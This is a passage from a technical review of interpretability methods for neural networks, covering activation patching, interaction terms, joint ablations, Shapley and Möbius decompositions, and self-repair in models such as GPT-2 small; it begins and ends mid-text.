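$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top\, \bar H\, \delta_B$$

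The residual stream's values in the four runs are the corners of a parallelogram with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. The Hessian of Ψ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram.

The formula follows from comparing two parallel sides of the parallelogram. PIE is the change in Ψ along $\delta_M$ when the bypass is corrupted, and NIE is the change along $\delta_M$ when the bypass is clean. They differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope of Ψ along $\delta_M$. A second derivative measures this change in slope, and integrating it over the parallelogram gives INT.

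If *m* and *b* are the signals from the component and the bypass, the product *mb* is a smooth version of the AND toy case. Its slope in *m* is *b*, which rises from 0 to 1 as the bypass goes from corrupted to clean. The mixed second derivative is 1 and both displacements are 1, so INT is 1. The function *m* + *b* − *mb* is a smooth version of OR, with a mixed second derivative of −1 and an INT of −1.

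The size of INT is at most the length of $\delta_M$ times the length of $\delta_B$ times the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. INT is zero if the component's output or the bypass is the same on both inputs, or if their effects on the output add, as they do when the later layers are linear (plus a constant) over the parallelogram. Positive and negative curvature can also cancel, so INT can be zero even when the later layers are not linear there.

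The measurements fit this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Heads in the last layer have only one MLP and a normalization between them and the output, and these add little curvature. For example, the negative name mover 11.10 has an NIE of −0.83 but an INT of only 0.02.

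### How much the two directions disagree

To find out how often the direction matters in practice, they ranked all attention heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
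| IOI | The names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word replaces a profession or pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Other names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Other names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

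The rankings agree when the two prompts are nearly the same, as the curvature formula predicts for small displacements. This also helps explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed only a single pronoun, found that the effects of attention heads were nearly additive. The IOI rows show that the choice of corrupted prompt matters even when the model and task stay the same.

These correlations include many heads with almost no effect, whose order hardly matters, so a low value may exaggerate the practical disagreement. But on IOI, the rankings also disagree about some of the most important heads. For GPT-2 small, with all names replaced in the corrupted prompt, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects, in units of logit difference:

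| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

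When the model runs on a sentence about other people, restoring head 9.9 alone raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 2.6. In the clean run, replacing the head lowers that difference by only 0.3 logits, because the head matters much less when the rest of the network is also processing the clean sentence. The result for head 9.6 is even more misleading, because replacing it improves the model's answer even though it is also a name mover.

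The S-inhibition head 8.6 shows the opposite pattern. It steers the name movers away from "John", which is useful only when both "Mary" and "John" are in the sentence. The corrupted sentence contains neither name, so restoring the head's output in that run has almost no effect.

Sampling error cannot explain these differences. For head 9.9, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.07 for PIE and ±0.04 for NIE. But the effects vary widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of PIE is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

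### Compiled test programs

INT is close to zero in most models made with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits. Because they know the program, they know which components should matter and can check whether a method finds them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a benchmark collection. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

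This happens because Tracr gives each variable of the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can interact with its bypass only if some later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

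A method that ignores interactions can therefore score perfectly on most of these programs and still misrank heads in a trained model. The programs are still useful for catching methods that fail even without interactions, but success on them is weak evidence that a method will work on GPT-2, where training did not keep the variables separate.

### From a patching score to a component's importance

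Researchers who rank components by a single patching score rely on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. Patching directly changes the activation of one component and nothing else.
2. Any change in the output is therefore an effect of changing that activation.
3. The effect would be the same whatever the rest of the network was processing.
4. The score is therefore a property of the component, and a component with a higher score is more important.

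The argument fails at premise 3. The experimenter controls the input and the weights, so the patch causes the whole change in the output. But the size of that change depends on the bypass whenever INT is not zero. We can conclude only that exchanging these two activations has this effect while the rest of the network is in this state.

Noising starts from the intact model on normal input, which is arguably the state researchers want to understand. NIE measures how much performance the model would lose without the component's clean activation, but it gives strange results as a measure of importance. In the OR case, both signals score zero although together they produce the entire output. In GPT-2 small, head 9.6 looks harmful. *Slaying the Hydra* reports noising scores of 0.74 for the backup name movers and only 0.14 for the name movers themselves.

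Denoising has the opposite weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares patching a component's activation with removing the component's contribution through its weights (ablation). The effect of patching depends on how much the component's activity differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on how active it is on one of them. Patching a component that has the same large activity on both inputs would have no effect, but ablating it could do great damage. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.

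A score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a patching result as an average over a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, and argues that researchers should state both and give a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that 738 randomly drawn cases are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Using more prompts makes the average more precise but does not remove the difference between NIE and PIE.

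### Removing the interaction or using it

Denoising avoids any distortion from INT, because PIE contains no interaction term. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking by PIE misses a different part of the IOI circuit. Ranking by NIE puts all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while ranking by PIE puts only head 5.5 there, in 19th place. Restoring one of these heads has no effect unless the heads that use its signal also have the right names.

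An experimenter who ranks heads by NIE instead of PIE will still overlook some, but different ones. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers and rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

Another remedy is to choose a corrupted prompt very similar to the clean one, which makes INT small. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, NIE and PIE nearly agree. But both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching no longer reveals most of the components that detect the repetition, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by NIE.

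*Slaying the Hydra* proposes holding some later components at their pre-patch values so that they cannot compensate. In the rock example, this means ensuring that Billy's rock never hits. Experimenters seldom know in advance which components to hold fixed, so the method averages over many choices, and over different sets of patched components. The name movers then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This restores the expected order, but each score is now an average over many altered states of the network, not the effect of one patch in the intact model.

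Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead recommend keeping and reporting INT. They take this view from medical statistics, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such a term can describe a real biological process. One of their examples is acid reflux, which damages the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. If the damage heals once the reflux stops, it can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. The effect of the damage then depends on the reflux that caused it, which a doctor would want to know.

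In the IOI circuit, the signs of PIE and INT separate three patterns:

| PIE | INT | Interpretation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The head can do the job alone, but matters less when the rest of the network is also on the clean input | Name movers, five of the eight backup heads |
| Near zero | Positive | The head is useful only together with other components | Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and roughly the S-inhibition heads |
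| Negative | Positive | The head lowers performance, but less so when the rest of the network is on the clean input | Negative name movers |

A noising experiment already records the activations on both inputs, so measuring INT for this diagnosis takes only one additional patched run per component and prompt pair. Some researchers now routinely combine both directions. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) evaluates each set of heads by removal and by recovery.

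The patterns are easier to interpret in the IOI circuit than elsewhere because Wang and colleagues had already established what most of its heads do. If a model spreads a function over many components, INT may reflect a mixture of relationships. Even in this circuit, the backup head 9.7 has a positive INT, and two others have values near zero. INT also measures a head's interaction with everything in its bypass at once, so a negative value may suggest redundancy but cannot identify which other component is involved. To identify that component, an experimenter has to perturb it and the head together.

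## Joint perturbations: redundancy, dependence and cooperation

To find out which component another one depends on, an experimenter removes the two separately and then together. If they contribute independently, the joint damage equals the sum of the separate damages. The pairwise interaction is the difference:

$$E(A,B) = d(A,B) - d(A) - d(B)$$

Here *d* is the damage, the drop in performance compared with the intact network. The formula can also be written as $[d(A,B) - d(B)] - d(A)$, which is how much the damage from removing A changes once B is gone. Exchanging A and B gives the same number, so *E* shows that two components are coupled but not which of them acts on the other.

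Three simple arrangements give three different values:

| Arrangement | *d*(A) | *d*(B) | *d*(A,B) | *E*(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: either component is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Serial chain: B processes the output of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Independent parts: each supplies half of the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The duplicates are the OR case from the previous section. In the chain, removing either component eliminates the whole output, so removing the other as well has no further effect.

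### Sets of three or more

With three components, an experimenter subtracts everything that the single components and the pairs already explain:

$$E(A,B,C) = d(A,B,C) - d(A,B) - d(A,C) - d(B,C) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C)$$

The same alternation of signs, known as inclusion and exclusion, works for a set *T* of any size:

$$E(T)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,d(R), \qquad d(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}E(T)$$

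For a single component, *E* is its damage. The first formula is called the Möbius transform. The second reverses it, giving the damage from removing a set as the sum of the terms for all its subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the effect of noising several components at once is also a sum of such terms, where the term for a single component is its NIE.

Suppose three components are copies of one another. Removing one or two of them has no effect, and removing all three has an effect of 1. Every single and pairwise term is zero, and *E*(A,B,C) is +1, so a study that tested every pair would find nothing. Now suppose the three components form a chain, so that removing any one, two or all three has a total effect of 1. Each pair then has an interaction of −1, and the three-way term is 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. The three-way term is the same in both cases, although the arrangements are opposites.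 In the chain, it only corrects for overlap that the pairwise terms subtract too many times. The sign of a higher-order term therefore means little without the lower-order terms.

### Two opposite meanings of redundancy

Papers on joint ablation use the word "redundancy" for both signs of *E*. Wang found that removing groups of heads in the communication map together did more damage than the sum of their separate damages, and called this the signature of redundancy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, uses "coupling" for damage above the sum and "redundancy" for damage below it. In AlphaMed-8B, one of its models, removing attention heads and selected MLP components together did about 24% less damage than the sum. Jain and colleagues read damage above the sum as a sign of dependencies between heads. Removing their top ten heads together did 1.27 to 1.48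 times the summed damage for two of the sycophantic characters, but 0.96 times for the warm one.

The two usages describe different facts. If removing both components does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, this can mean that they substitute for each other, as duplicates do. If it does less, the two removals destroy partly the same thing. This happens when components carry overlapping information, but also when they form a chain, where neither can replace the other. Damage below the sum can also be an effect of the scale, because once accuracy has fallen to zero, a further removal cannot lower it.

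"Synergy" is ambiguous too, because researchers start from different baselines. Let *v*(S) be the performance when only the components in S work. Two components cooperate if they add more together than separately, which makes $v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$ positive. When the network consists of just these two components, this quantity is exactly −*E*(A,B). The links of a chain therefore have a synergy of +1 for someone who builds the network up and an interaction of −1 for someone who takes it apart. (INT in the previous section was positive for AND and negative for OR for a similar reason.)

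*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses "synergy" and "redundancy" in yet another sense. It ranks heads by these two properties and tests the ranking by adding noise to the heads. Noise in the most synergistic quarter degraded performance more than noise in random or redundant heads. Damage to redundant elements should have little effect, as the paper argues, but only if enough copies remain undamaged.

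*E* also depends on the performance measure. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 1, removing either component alone lowers this to 0.5, and removing both lowers it to 0.25. Measured in probability, the damages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so *E* is −0.25. But *E* is zero in log-probability, because the damage from removing both components equals the sum of the individual damages.

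Whether a network has interactions also depends on which components are used to describe it. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, used Tracr to compile programs that detect an A followed by a B. The compiled network has coordinates for the current token, the previous token and the finished detection. An additive formula could predict the detector perfectly from all the coordinates, because one of them already contained the answer. For the same program, an additive formula using only the token coordinates explained about half of the variation, and adding products of pairs made the prediction perfect again.

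### Two weight rows that matter only together

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found an extreme interaction in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of DNA sequences. They studied ten rows of MLP output weights, chosen for their unusually large outputs, each of which writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. They set rows to zero, separately and in combination, and measured the increase in the model's prediction error (its loss) on 256 stretches of the human genome.

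Removing row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 of the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the separate increases (*E* = +2.0118). An experimenter who ranked rows by single ablations would have dismissed both rows.

To check that interactions mattered beyond this pair, they fitted two formulas to the damage from various combinations of the ten rows. One formula gave each row a fixed contribution, and the other added a term for each of the 45 pairs. The additive formula had an R² of 0.58 on 20 combinations held back from the fitting, and the pairwise formula had an R² of 0.79. The pair 264 and 294 had the largest pairwise coefficient, although the fitting procedure treated it the same as every other pair.

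The numbers resemble those of duplicates, but the experiment did not establish what the two rows do. The interaction depends strongly on the size of the perturbation. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved the two rows instead of deleting them, *E* was only 0.0528. If the interaction scaled with the product of the two perturbations, it would have been a quarter of its full value, about 0.50. Most of the interaction therefore appears only when the rows are nearly or completely removed, and Tzanakakis and colleagues caution that full ablation can push a network into an abnormal regime.

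### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is a better test of interpretation because researchers know roughly what its heads do. The S-inhibition heads use signals from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, so an S-inhibition head paired with any of these earlier heads should behave like a serial chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 such pairs and found a negative interaction in every one, from −0.004 to −0.503.

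Positive interactions are harder to interpret. The name movers and their backups have one, as expected of components that can replace each other: on one sentence template, Erramilli measured separate damages of 0.463 and 0.350 and a joint damage of 1.869. But the name movers interact even more strongly with the negative name movers, which do the opposite job. Over eight sentence forms with 128 pairs of names, mean ablation changed the logit difference as follows:

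| Heads removed | Change in the logit difference | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | −0.304 | 0.304 |
| Negative name movers | +2.270 | −2.270 |
| Both groups | +0.136 | −0.136 |

The interaction is −0.136 − 0.304 + 2.270 = +1.830. The negative name movers suppress names that earlier heads have written. When the name movers are working, removing this suppression helps the right answer a great deal. Once the name movers are gone, there is much less to suppress, so removing the negative name movers hardly helps. Joint damage can therefore exceed the sum of the separate damages when components oppose each other as well as when they substitute for each other, and only the separate damages distinguish the two cases. Pairs do not explain everything here either, since a three-way interaction of 0.319 remains among the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers.

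In a larger experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the circuit with all the other heads. They ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences and replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with those the same heads produced on a sentence about other people.

| Heads replaced | Number | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 |
| The IOI circuit | 26 | 4.75 |
| Heads outside the circuit | 118 | 1.44 |

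Replacing the circuit alone did more damage than replacing every head, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 sentences. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two components, their interaction is the joint damage minus the damage from replacing each separately, 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when computed from the unrounded values.

The effect of the heads outside the circuit reverses depending on whether the circuit is working. While it is working, replacing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit has been replaced, replacing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Their contribution therefore changes from +1.44 to −1.08, and this change of −2.52 is the interaction.

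If the intact model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured in 2022, replacing all heads left almost no preference between the names, while replacing only the circuit left a clear preference for "John".

Researchers often judge a circuit by removing everything outside it and checking how much performance remains. The 1.44 comes from such a test, but it describes the other heads only while the circuit is intact. The interaction is also a sum of the terms for every set that contains at least one head from each group, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

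### Overlapping damage in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's gene activity as a sequence of tokens. Earlier work on the model had tested 20 pairs of learned features, each from a single biological pathway. The joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov tested eight triplets of features on 200 cells each, perturbing the features singly, in pairs and all together, and measured the effects on features in a later layer.

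For the seven triplets whose features came from one pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the individual effects. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were below the sum and seven were above it. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and concludes that it increases as more features are removed.

Removing one of these features alone has an effect, so they are not duplicates in the earlier sense. At most, their effects overlap. Pairwise overlap more than accounts for the lower ratio for triplets, so that ratio doesn't show an additional three-way redundancy. If each feature has an effect of 1, the average pairwise ratio of 0.75 within these triplets gives each pair a joint effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Three such interactions would lower the triplet's joint effect from 3 to 1.5. The measured ratio gives about 1.8, so the three-way term is about +0.3.

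There are also reasons to doubt that shared biology causes the overlap. The one triplet that combined two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, as low as the others. The way the study measures effects may also lower the ratios. When tracing single features, Kendiukhov used Cohen's *d*, a mean change divided by a standard deviation. If the ratios use this measure too, with the standard deviation of the change itself, then two equal, independent effects double the mean but multiply the standard deviation by only √2, which gives a ratio of 0.71. Three give 0.58. These values are close to the measured ones, even though the effects in this calculation do not interact.

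### Shapley values and a network that plays Space Invaders

Instead of reporting every interaction, researchers can average a component's effect over many combinations of removals. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by adding the components to an empty network in every possible order and averaging the gain from adding component *i*:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

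*N* is the set of all *n* components, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The values of all components add up to the difference in performance between the full and the empty network. The same number follows from the interaction terms:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{E(T)}{|T|}$$

Each interaction is divided equally among its members, whatever their roles.

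Neuroscientists tried this method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, on a network small enough to understand fully. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections and had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They first removed each neuron and each connection, one at a time. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including that one, did almost no damage.

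Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it, so in the intact network it stays silent. Without the inhibition it becomes overactive, and the player stops moving. When the experimenters also removed the excitatory input, neuron 0 fell silent again and the score recovered. Neuroscientists call this a Sprague effect, after experiments in which a second brain lesion restored behaviour that the first had disrupted.

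Suppose removing the inhibition lowers performance by 1, while removing the input, or both together, has no effect. The interaction is then −1. Each connection's Shapley value is its individual effect plus half the interaction, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the inhibition and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the input. The actual analysis gave a similar result. It ranked the inhibitory connection highest and gave a large negative value only to the excitatory input, which had little effect when removed alone. It also ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron. The experimenters estimated these values from about 1,000 random orders because 51 connections have more than 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations.

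Tzanakakis and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Deleting row 161 of one MLP's output weights raised the loss by 287.2%, and deleting row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but deleting both raised it by only 2.1%. They repeated the measurements with separate code to check that the result didn't come from failing to restore the weights between tests, and got identical numbers. They do not know why the second deletion cancels the damage from the first. Row 227 of the same layer interacted positively with row 749 (+71.8 percentage points) and negatively with row 161 (−119.5), so the sign of the interaction can differ between pairs within one layer.

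Averaging loses this kind of information. In the table at the start of this section, every component has a Shapley value of 0.5, whether it is a duplicate, a link in a chain or an independent part. Someone who wants to disable the function needs to know which it is, because removing one link is enough but removing one duplicate has no effect. The average also gives weight to heavily damaged networks that never occur in normal operation, which is how the excitatory input could receive a negative value although it did no harm in the intact network.

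The method can still rank components in large models. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model whose 32 layers each contain eight alternative MLPs, called experts. They ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, while removing the 40 highest-ranked lowered it to zero.

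Dixit and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant experts, but low Shapley values are not evidence of duplicates, because duplicates split the credit for what they do. Many of the 70 experts may contribute little to arithmetic.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic contributions

*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) uses Möbius inversion to divide the effects of interventions into those three components instead of reporting a single average. In systems ranging from logic gates to a transformer, the division depended on the context and the system's parameters.

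Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, define the three parts by how much a component helps in different contexts. A context is a set of other components that are working. Let π be the gain from adding the component when none of the others in the study are working. Then

$$U = \text{smallest gain}, \qquad R = \pi - U, \qquad S = \text{largest gain} - \pi$$

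*U* is the unique part, *R* the redundant part and *S* the synergistic part. A duplicate adds 1 on its own and nothing when its copy is present, so it has *R* = 1 and *S* = 0. A link in a chain adds nothing on its own and 1 when the other link is present, so it has *R* = 0 and *S* = 1. The Shapley value is 0.5 in both cases.

They applied this to ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and measured all 1,024 combinations with mean ablation. These are five of the results, in units of logit difference:

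| Head | Role | π | *U* | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |

Aghilar and colleagues treat π as the score from patching one head, and describe heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 as nearly invisible to it. That description fits 9.9 and 4.11 better than 10.0, which lowers performance by 0.235. All three help substantially when combined with certain other heads. For example, head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 have a pairwise synergy of 0.282 and no measurable redundancy, as expected for two heads connected in series.

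π, as the paper formally defines it, describes a model in which the other nine heads are ablated. Like denoising, it can therefore miss heads such as 4.11 that matter in the intact model.

*U* and *S* each depend on the most extreme of 512 contexts, which may be unusual. They also do not identify which partners are involved, so Aghilar and colleagues compute scores for pairs as well. The paper's summary describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but its averages show more synergy than redundancy among the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039).

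Their argument against giving each pair a single signed score uses a function of three random bits that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the result, so some standard pair scores are zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ±1/4. The baseline matters here too. The effect is purely three-way when the function is built up, but it is already visible in pairs when an experimenter starts from the complete function and replaces bits with random ones. Replacing one, two or all three bits raises the expected squared error by the same 1/2, so every pair has an *E* of −1/2.

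### The cost of testing combinations

A network with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triplets and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs. Each test also has to cover many prompts.

Higher-order interactions are also harder to measure precisely. A pairwise interaction combines four measured performances, and a three-way interaction combines eight. If the measurements have independent and equally large errors, the error is 2 times that of a single measurement for a pairwise interaction and 2.8 times for a three-way interaction. Using the same prompts for every measurement reduces this error. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* does not interpret its smaller interactions because nobody has replicated them.

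The simplest way to save work is to select a few components first. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a screen that ablates heads one at a time, keeps the five most selective for a task and then measures all 31 of their non-empty subsets. But screening components by the damage each causes when removed alone discards duplicates. It would have discarded the two DNABERT-2 rows, which Tzanakakis and colleagues selected by their activity instead. Another option is to remove one component that is known to matter and then test all the others in its absence, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). This takes about *n* tests for each component removed first.

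Researchers can also remove many components at once and work out the individual effects from the combined results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach to find task-specific heads. The method needs far fewer runs than ablating heads one by one, but it assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects add.

The approach extends to interactions if most of them are close to zero. Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components and 2,016 possible pairs, in which only two single effects and two pairs mattered. Between 64 and 72 combined removals were enough to find the pairs and predict new combinations accurately. *SPEX* (2025) and its more efficient successor *ProxySPEX* (2025) use related methods to find important combinations of inputs to language models. According to *Reconciling Contradictory Views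 on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), one such method scales as *nK* log *n* when only *K* interactions matter. These methods lose their efficiency if a network has many moderate interactions instead of a few strong ones.

Adding pairwise terms is often enough to improve predictions without testing every combination. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) measured 160 combinations of 13 IOI heads and predicted the average damage from 320 others. The mean error was 0.486 logits with an additive formula and 0.395 with one that included interactions between the three groups of heads. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, however, *Mechanistic Tomography* reports that a calibrated additive formula reached an R² of 0.98 and that pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement.

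Adding more tests reveals some kinds of interaction better than others. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built networks with known redundant and cooperating pairs and trained a model to predict the effects of untested removals. Raising the number of pairwise tests from 4 to 56 cut the prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The method reliably recovered the redundant pairs, but not the cooperating ones.

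## Compensation after damage: self-repair and dormant backups

Removing a component may leave the model's answer unchanged even though the component normally produces it. Another component may have been producing the same answer all along, which philosophers call overdetermination, or a backup may become active only when the first component fails, which they call preemption. A single ablation gives the same null result in both cases.

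### Two rocks and one bottle

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the difference with the two children from the section on single perturbations. It is preemption if Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, and overdetermination if both rocks hit at the same moment.

Neurons can overdetermine an output through saturation. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, removing just one barely lowers the third's activation, so neither seems to matter. In preemption, the primary component also triggers something that cancels the backup's effect, and removing the primary restores that effect.

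Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination, because an experimenter can ablate a component already known to matter and look for others that have become important. In overdetermination neither component stands out, so the experimenter has to search over sets of components. Mueller expects ordinary ablation to find the primary component in preemption, but ablation would miss it if the backup compensated perfectly.

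An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by removing one component and freezing the other at the output it had in the intact network. The network will still give the same answer if both components were already at work, but not if the second has to increase its output to compensate.

Mueller classifies the backup name movers in GPT-2 small as preemption, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with the same effect usually add to each other, so each has a measurable effect alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLP layers in GPT-2 small while it completed ranges of years. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the single drops by 0.216, so the layers partly compensate for each other, but ablating either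 one alone still has a measurable effect. The two DNABERT-2 rows from the previous section come closer to overdetermination because they belong to the same layer, so removing one cannot change the output of the other.

Compensation can also stop dependence from carrying through a chain of causes. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, removing a component can change its backup, and the backup can determine the answer, yet the answer can stay the same. An experimenter who records only the output would miss both dependencies.

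### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers in 2022, when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small and the model kept most of its preference for the right name. They then looked for other heads with a direct effect on the logit difference, and labelled eight as backups because their effects exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Only four behave like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and two attend more to the subject.

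In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer while a model recalled facts, another layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's highest-scoring token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so could teach a network to cope with missing units. *Momentum Attention* (2026) compares the compensation between layers to current redistributing itself in an electrical circuit.

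Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected tasks to ordinary text. They ablated single heads in several models, using a million tokens of training text for most of them. For each head they computed the direct effect (DE), which is what the head's output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through later components. They then compared the change in the direct effect with the change in the logit itself:

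$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct logit. If resample ablation removes this contribution but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but ablating them still lowered the correct logit. Repair also varied widely across tokens. For the same head in Pythia-410M, it was negligible on some tokens and exceeded the head's whole direct effect on others, where the model did better without the head. For head 20.14, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablation on that token. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

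### Repair by normalization

One mechanism is normalization, which can compensate for damage without any other head or neuron responding. Removing a head whose output pointed in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream shortens the residual vector. The final normalization then divides by a smaller scale factor, which makes the remaining contributions larger.

If *S* is the scale before ablation and *S*′ the scale after it, and no other component lies between the head and the output, then

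$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the repair, (*S*/*S*′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE). It depends on how large the remaining logit is, not on what the head was doing. Take a correct token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it:

| *S*/*S*′ | Change in the logit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
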